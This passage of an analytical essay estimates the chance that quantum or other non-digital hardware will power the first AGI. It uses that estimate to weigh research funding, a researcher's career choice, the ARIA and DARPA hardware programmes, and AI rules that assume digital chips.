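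The hardware question differs from ordinary forecasting questions because it is conditional on AGI arriving by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that researchers don't yet know how much it has improved. Estimates from several AIs also aren't independent, because their training data overlap heavily and probably include Moreno's and Sevilla's posts. An AI's list of reasons may be more useful than its estimate, since a reader can check whether any of the reasons are new.

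### Combining several numbers

Suppose three people give 1%, 5% and 13% for the same claim, under the same definitions. The plain average is

(1% + 5% + 13%) / 3 = 6.3%

The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root:

(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1494)^(1/3) = 0.043

Odds of 0.043 correspond to a probability of 4.1%. The geometric mean is lower than the plain average because it depends on ratios rather than differences. The step from 1% to 5% is larger as a ratio, although the step from 5% to 13% is larger in percentage points.

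The plain average is correct when exactly one person is right and nobody can tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with an example of two experts who give 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The plain average also suits estimates that rest on incompatible assumptions. If the 1%, 5% and 13% each assumed a different date for AGI, the forecaster should average them, weighting each by the probability of the date it assumes.

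The geometric mean is usually better when each person has considered everything they know and has some evidence the others lack. It has also tended to do better in tests on past forecasts. But one overconfident person can dominate the result. If one person says 5% and another says one in a billion, the geometric mean is about 1 in 140,000, while the plain average is 2.5%. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero. Before using the geometric mean, a forecaster should ask anyone with an extremely small number to defend it, and leave the number out if they can't.

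Neither method removes an error that everyone shares. If the errors of *n* people, measured on the logarithm of the odds, have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them reduces the error only as much as this many independent people would:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If people's estimates have a correlation of 0.8, three of them carry as much information as 1.15 independent estimates, and a hundred carry only as much as 1.25. Correlations could well be that high among people who estimate the chance of a quantum AGI, because most of them rely on the same few arguments about speedups and error correction.

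Suppose all three people had relied on the same faulty calculation, and correcting it tripled each person's odds. Their estimates would become 2.9%, 13.6% and 31%. The plain average would rise from 6.3% to 15.8% and the geometric result from 4.1% to 11.4%. No one could have detected the shared error from the original three estimates, however far apart they were.

The allowance for a broken argument therefore still applies after pooling. With the same figures as before, the pooled 4.1% becomes 0.9 × 4.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 4.7%. The forecaster has to ask the three people whether their own numbers already include the allowance, because if they do, adding it here would count it twice.

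## Using the estimate to choose research

Research on quantum AGI could be worth money and time even if the probability of a quantum AGI is only 1.4%, because research on an unlikely outcome can do more good than research on a likely one.

### Comparing two uses of a dollar

Some work helps only if a particular kind of hardware produces AGI. The expected good from spending one more dollar on it is

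*p* × *V* × *m*

where *p* is the probability of that hardware, *V* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem if that hardware wins, and *m* is the fraction of the problem that one more dollar solves. The same formula works for an hour of someone's time.

At the estimate of 1.4%, a project that is useful only if AGI runs mostly on quantum computers has to do 0.986/0.014, or about 70, times as much good per dollar if it turns out to be useful as a project that is useful only if AGI doesn't. The two projects then have the same expected good per dollar.

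| Probability of the quantum world | How many times as much good per dollar |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 249 |
| 1.4% | 70 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 30% | 2.3 |

The last row uses the illustrative chance that the first AGI uses a quantum computer for anything. That number is better for the research Mazeika wanted from Moreno, on what a superintelligence could do with a quantum computer. This research needs to be only about 2.3 times as good per dollar, or less, because a later superintelligence is even more likely than the first AGI to have access to one.

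For research that depends on a mostly quantum AGI, a factor of 70 would have to come mainly from *m*, because far fewer people work on the problem. *V* is unlikely to differ that much. A mostly quantum AGI might be harder to supervise, but losing control of it would do about as much damage as losing control of a digital one.

#### Crowding

The first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest and most useful things to do. A simple way to model this is to assume that an extra dollar does good in inverse proportion to what others already spend. Suppose that safety work useful only for digital AGI receives $200 million a year, and that the stakes are the same in both worlds. The next dollar does equal good in either place when quantum-only safety work receives

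$200 million × 0.014/0.986 = $2.8 million

Below that, the next dollar should go to the quantum work, even at a probability of 1.4%. At 5%, the threshold is $10.5 million. Under this rule, the best share of the budget for each world equals that world's probability.

The rule fails for very small budgets, where it implies that the first dollar does almost unlimited good. But a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to start on it. For example, a safety researcher has little to study without the algorithm that a quantum AGI would use.

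#### Work that helps in both worlds

Suppose one method of checking an AI relies on reading its internal state, and does 100 units of good if AGI is digital and none if it is quantum. Its expected value is 98.6 units. A method that relies only on inputs and outputs would work equally well on any hardware, so it would need to do 98.6 units of good to match the first. A funder should therefore prefer research that doesn't depend on hardware when the alternatives are about equally good, but should give up no more than 1.4% of the usefulness in the digital case to get it.

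#### The value of information

Before deciding, a funder can pay for a study of the probability that quantum hardware will produce AGI. Suppose the funder has $10 million and thinks quantum-only work would do 30 times as much good per dollar if quantum hardware produces AGI as digital work would if digital hardware does. Quantum-only work is then the better choice if the probability is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. At 1.4%, the money should go to digital work.

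Suppose a study has a 10% chance of raising the probability to 8% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.67%, which average to 1.4%. If the probability rises to 8%, each dollar of quantum work is worth 30 × 0.08 = 2.4 and each dollar of digital work 0.92, so switching from digital to quantum work gains 1.48 per dollar. With a 10% chance of that gain, the study is worth about as much as another $1.5 million of digital work.

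If quantum work were only five times as good in its own world, the funder would need a probability above 16.7% to switch. The same study could then never change the decision, so it would have no value.

### Sevilla's advice to philanthropists

In his 2019 report, Sevilla advised philanthropists concerned with the long-term future against directly funding quantum computing research, and advised readers against pursuing careers in it for philanthropic reasons. He did favour about 100 hours of research into when quantum computers would arrive and whether governments could regulate them.

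One of his main reasons was that the field was crowded. According to figures he collected, quantum technology had about 7,000 researchers and a combined budget of $1.5 billion in 2015, so an extra $1 million from a philanthropist would have raised the budget by less than 0.1 per cent. Google, IBM and Microsoft were also investing in quantum machine learning. Sevilla added that speeding up AI might be undesirable, in which case *V* would be negative and a more effective project would do more harm.

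He found little reason to fund quantum computing for other purposes either. Two biosecurity specialists, Jassi Pannu and Gregory Lewis, gave him the impression that better simulation of proteins would help biological design only a little, because no single bottleneck limited biological design. Eric Drexler, who works on building things atom by atom, told him that existing digital simulations were accurate enough for that work. Governments and industry were paying for new encryption that quantum computers can't break.

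The case for the 100-hour study depended on what it might reveal. Sevilla thought quantum timelines were unusually easy to study because the theory was largely complete and most of the remaining work was engineering. The need for special equipment and a large initial investment also kept the number of organisations small enough to map. At $100 an hour, the study would have cost $10,000, less than 1% of the $1.5 million in the earlier example. Sevilla thought another 100 hours on his own report could well change some of its conclusions significantly. The forecasting model he published with Riedel in 2020 covered the part about timing.

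### Whether alignment research should plan for quantum hardware

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019) concluded that alignment researchers need not plan for quantum hardware, because a quantum computer acts as a faster computer, not a new kind of algorithm. Quantum researchers mostly look for faster ways to solve problems that are already precisely stated. Alignment researchers were still trying to state theirs, and Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case where quantum computing had helped with that.

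They also argued that a safe design should stay safe when the AI runs faster. They wouldn't call a design safe if its safety failed once the AI got exponentially more computing power. A researcher can therefore imagine a very fast digital computer and ignore the quantum details, just as researchers rarely need to know whether a model will run on GPUs.

Sevilla and Moreno's main exception was supervision that depends on inspecting an AI's internal state as it runs, since measuring a quantum state disturbs it. This exception covers more of the field now than in 2019, when most alignment research was about designing the right incentives. They also left open whether quantum computers would favour certain AI designs. If so, knowing which designs could make alignment research easier.

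### Moreno's decision

Moreno proposed to spend one to three hours a month watching quantum computing, or 0.6% to 1.9% of a 160-hour working month. Under the crowding rule, with equal stakes, the forecaster's estimate of 1.4% would justify 2.2 hours and Moreno's own estimate of 5% would justify 8, so the proposal fits the forecaster's estimate better. Another reason to keep the hours low was that someone with a doctorate in quantum algorithms could catch up quickly if anything important happened, and so would lose little by waiting.

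Several readers of *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* objected to Moreno's plan to leave quantum computing. One argued that a few exceptional people do most of the good. A leading quantum start-up wanted to hire Moreno and no leading safety organisation had tried to, which suggested that Moreno was more likely to be exceptional at quantum computing. This could raise *m* a lot, but at Moreno's own estimate of 5%, it would have to make up for a factor of 19. The argument also supports studying how quantum computers might affect AI safety, which quantum start-ups don't pay people to do.

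Another reader suggested asking the safety group whether it would rather have Moreno or the money Moreno could donate from the better-paid job, and predicted that it would choose Moreno over ten times that money. A third suggested trying safety research independently for a couple of months, with the quantum job market to fall back on. Moreno replied that any trouble would probably show up after about a year, so two months would reveal little. That objection is sound, because the trial would be useful only if its result could change the decision.

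In April 2022, Moreno reluctantly chose the remote job at Xanadu, although one fund had agreed to pay for the safety research. Moreno's partner wanted to become a teacher and first needed to work in Spain, but the postdoc was in Chicago. Xanadu also paid more than anyone in Moreno's family had ever earned, and Moreno would learn some general machine learning and software skills there. Moreno planned to spend one day each weekend explaining papers on causality and AI safety, and hoped to do more in the field later.

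Moreno still thought that quantum computing was very unlikely to affect AI safety, but took a job in the field because where two people could live mattered more than the estimate.

### Britain's bet on cheaper AI hardware

Governments sometimes deliberately fund hardware that is unlikely to succeed. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act* lets the British agency ARIA give particular weight to the possible benefits of research with a high risk of failure. Bramhavar (2023) argues in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* that an ARIA programme should also aim for something that is unlikely to happen without the agency. In terms of the formula, ARIA looks for a high *m* and accepts a low *p*.

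Suraj Bramhavar directs ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, which aims to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. The programme began with a budget of £42 million over four years, according to Data Center Dynamics. In 2024 ARIA awarded almost £50 million to 12 projects, including £5 million to the chip start-up Fractile (Tech.eu, *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme*, 2024). Bramhavar had planned to fund large teams to build complete systems for outsiders to test, and to give smaller awards for radical ideas with little regard for whether anyone could manufacture them cheaply.

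ARIA concentrated on the cost of training because companies were already working on hardware to run finished models. AI developers soon found that models could get better answers by computing for longer after training. Bramhavar (2025), in *Moving Targets in AI*, admitted that the programme had not foreseen this. The 12 teams chose to keep cost as the goal instead of a technical measure such as operations per watt. ARIA agreed to pay for regular measurements of commercial hardware until autumn 2027 so the teams would know what they had to beat.

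In 2026 the programme turned to testing whole systems. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) explains that an improvement in one component can disappear once engineers add the memory, networking, power and cooling it needs. ARIA has committed £50 million to a Scaling Inference Lab, which will build a new rack of equipment every six months. Each rack contains one unproven technology, and users run real AI models on the rack. CommonAI (2026), the non-profit that runs the lab, received the first £16 million in February. The government added at least £20 million in June.

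ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page lists four groups of machines and a partner company for each. One is meant to get useful work out of cheap and older GPUs, one combines different kinds of processors, and one uses light to switch data between processors. Only the fourth, with Lumai, computes with light. If the first three succeed, they will mostly help digital chips. Much of this apparently risky portfolio could therefore be useful in the 95% of cases in which digital chips produce AGI.

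Lumai (2026) claims that its servers could use 90% less power than GPUs and cost about a tenth as much to own. The lab can check both claims, though probably not before 2027. Lumai's host, Kao Data (2026), expects five groups of machines to be running by early 2027.

The government has also promised to spend £150 million on novel chips from start-ups and other British firms, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. A promise to buy leaves more of the risk with the companies than a grant does, because a grant pays for the attempt.

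### America's test of quantum computers

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. "Useful" means that the value of its computing exceeds its cost. The money comes in stages:

| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award | Companies, 8 October 2026 |
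|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a machine and explains why it is plausible | $1 million | 2 |
| B | Plans the research, the risks and the prototypes | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Works with government testers to show that the machine can be built and will work | $300 million | 6 |

Google is in Stage A, and Quantinuum, QuEra and Xanadu (Moreno's choice) are in Stage B. IBM, IonQ, Atom Computing and Diraq joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. IonQ could receive up to $300 million through 2029, but payments after the first depend on future budgets and on DARPA.

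Paying in stages makes it much cheaper to consider many companies. At the maximum awards, funding 20 companies in Stage A, 11 in Stage B and 6 in Stage C would cost about $2 billion. Giving each of the 20 companies $300 million would cost $6 billion.

In March, DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) quoted its managing director, Micah Stoutimore, as saying that success by 2033 "now seems likely", though nobody knew which team would achieve it. DARPA now considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed, because the companies face different obstacles.

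A small calculation shows why that matters. If each of the six companies in Stage C had a 15% chance and their chances were unrelated, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.85⁶ = 62%

Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of an obstacle that would stop all the companies, and that each company's overall chance of success is still 15%. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls to 54%. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would be only 15%.

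DARPA's estimate is much higher than the illustrative forecaster's 15% chance of a machine large enough for AI by the end of 2032, but DARPA's machine could justify its cost by simulating molecules. DARPA also doesn't need any company to succeed, because it will have answered its question even if they all fail.

### Why a portfolio can hold bets that a person should refuse

A project with a 2% chance of producing benefits worth 100 times its cost returns twice its cost on average, but someone who spends a career on it will probably have nothing to show for it. A funder who backs 100 such projects has an 87% chance of at least one success if the projects succeed or fail independently. The funder should therefore welcome projects that a researcher would reasonably turn down, and should pay researchers well enough to make failure bearable.

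A funder can also divide its resources more finely than a single researcher can. If 1.4% of a field's effort should go to quantum AI, a field of 1,000 researchers can have 14 specialists. One person who spent 1.4% of their working time on it would have about two hours a month, enough to follow the news but not to do research.

A portfolio offers much less protection if all its bets can fail for the same reason. DARPA's companies use very different types of qubits, which protects it against a problem with any one type. But none of their machines will do most of an AGI's computing unless somebody finds the missing algorithm. A funder who cares about quantum AGI would learn more by paying a few people to look for that algorithm, or for proof that it can't exist, than by backing another machine.

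### Rules that assume digital chips

Many proposals for governing AI also depend on what hardware it uses. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that GPUs do. Grok 4's training took about 50 times that. With a quartic speedup, a quantum computer might do the same training with about a billion gates, 10¹⁶ times below the threshold. Lawyers could also dispute whether an optical computer performs floating-point operations when it passes light through a lens.

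Other rules could fail in a similar way. Inspectors can find a large AI data centre by its electricity use, but if ARIA's thousandfold goal applied to energy as well as cost, a job that now draws 100 megawatts would draw 100 kilowatts. Export controls on AI chips are practical because few factories can make the most advanced ones. One of ARIA's stated aims is to reduce dependence on those factories, which would help British companies but make the controls easier to avoid.

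Quantum computers may be the easiest of these kinds of hardware to regulate. Sevilla expected them to be relatively easy to track, because they need extreme physical conditions and a few large companies would own most of them. An efficient optical or analog server might be harder to track because it could sit in an ordinary data centre.

The illustrative table gives a 5% chance that something other than digital chips will account for most of the first AGI's computing cost. If a rule would be useless in all those cases, fixing it is worth up to about 5% of the rule's value. That would justify far more effort than it takes to add a clause letting regulators revise the threshold. Regulators could also test what a model can do, whatever it runs on. Converting every machine's work into equivalent digital operations would be harder, since two reasonable ways of counting can give opposite answers.

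### Events that should change the estimate

A forecaster who decides in advance how much each event should matter is less likely to overreact to news. The updates below are illustrations. Most of those for quantum computers change only one number in the earlier calculation, which includes an allowance for the argument being wrong. For example, if DARPA confirmed a design, the chance of a large enough machine by the end of 2032 might rise from 15% to 35%. The chance that such a machine arrives before AGI would then rise from about 13% to 17.5%, but the final estimate would hardly change.

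The updates for analog and photonic chips multiply the odds. A test that confirmed Lumai's claim would triple the odds for photonic chips, and a failed test would multiply them by 0.7. These two updates are consistent only if the forecaster gives the test about a 13% chance of success.

| Event | Update |
|---|---|
| Someone finds an algorithm with a quartic or better speedup for most of AI's work, including loading and readout, and it survives a year of checking | Quantum computers: 1.4% to 3.8% |
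| 2028 ends without AGI | Quantum computers: 1.4% to 1.8% |
| DARPA's testers confirm that a Stage C design can be built and will work | Quantum computers: 1.4% to 1.5% |
| All the Stage C companies fall years behind their plans | Quantum computers: 1.4% to 1.2% |
| New AI chips offer no more performance for the price at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2025 | Digital chips: 95% to 94%; quantum computers: 1.4% to 1.8% |
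| ARIA's lab confirms that Lumai's servers cost a tenth as much as GPUs for the same work | Photonic chips: 0.6% to 1.8% |
| ARIA's lab finds no large saving | Photonic chips: 0.6% to 0.4% |
| A leading AI lab moves most of the computing for a main model to analog chips | Analog chips: 1.5% to 13% |
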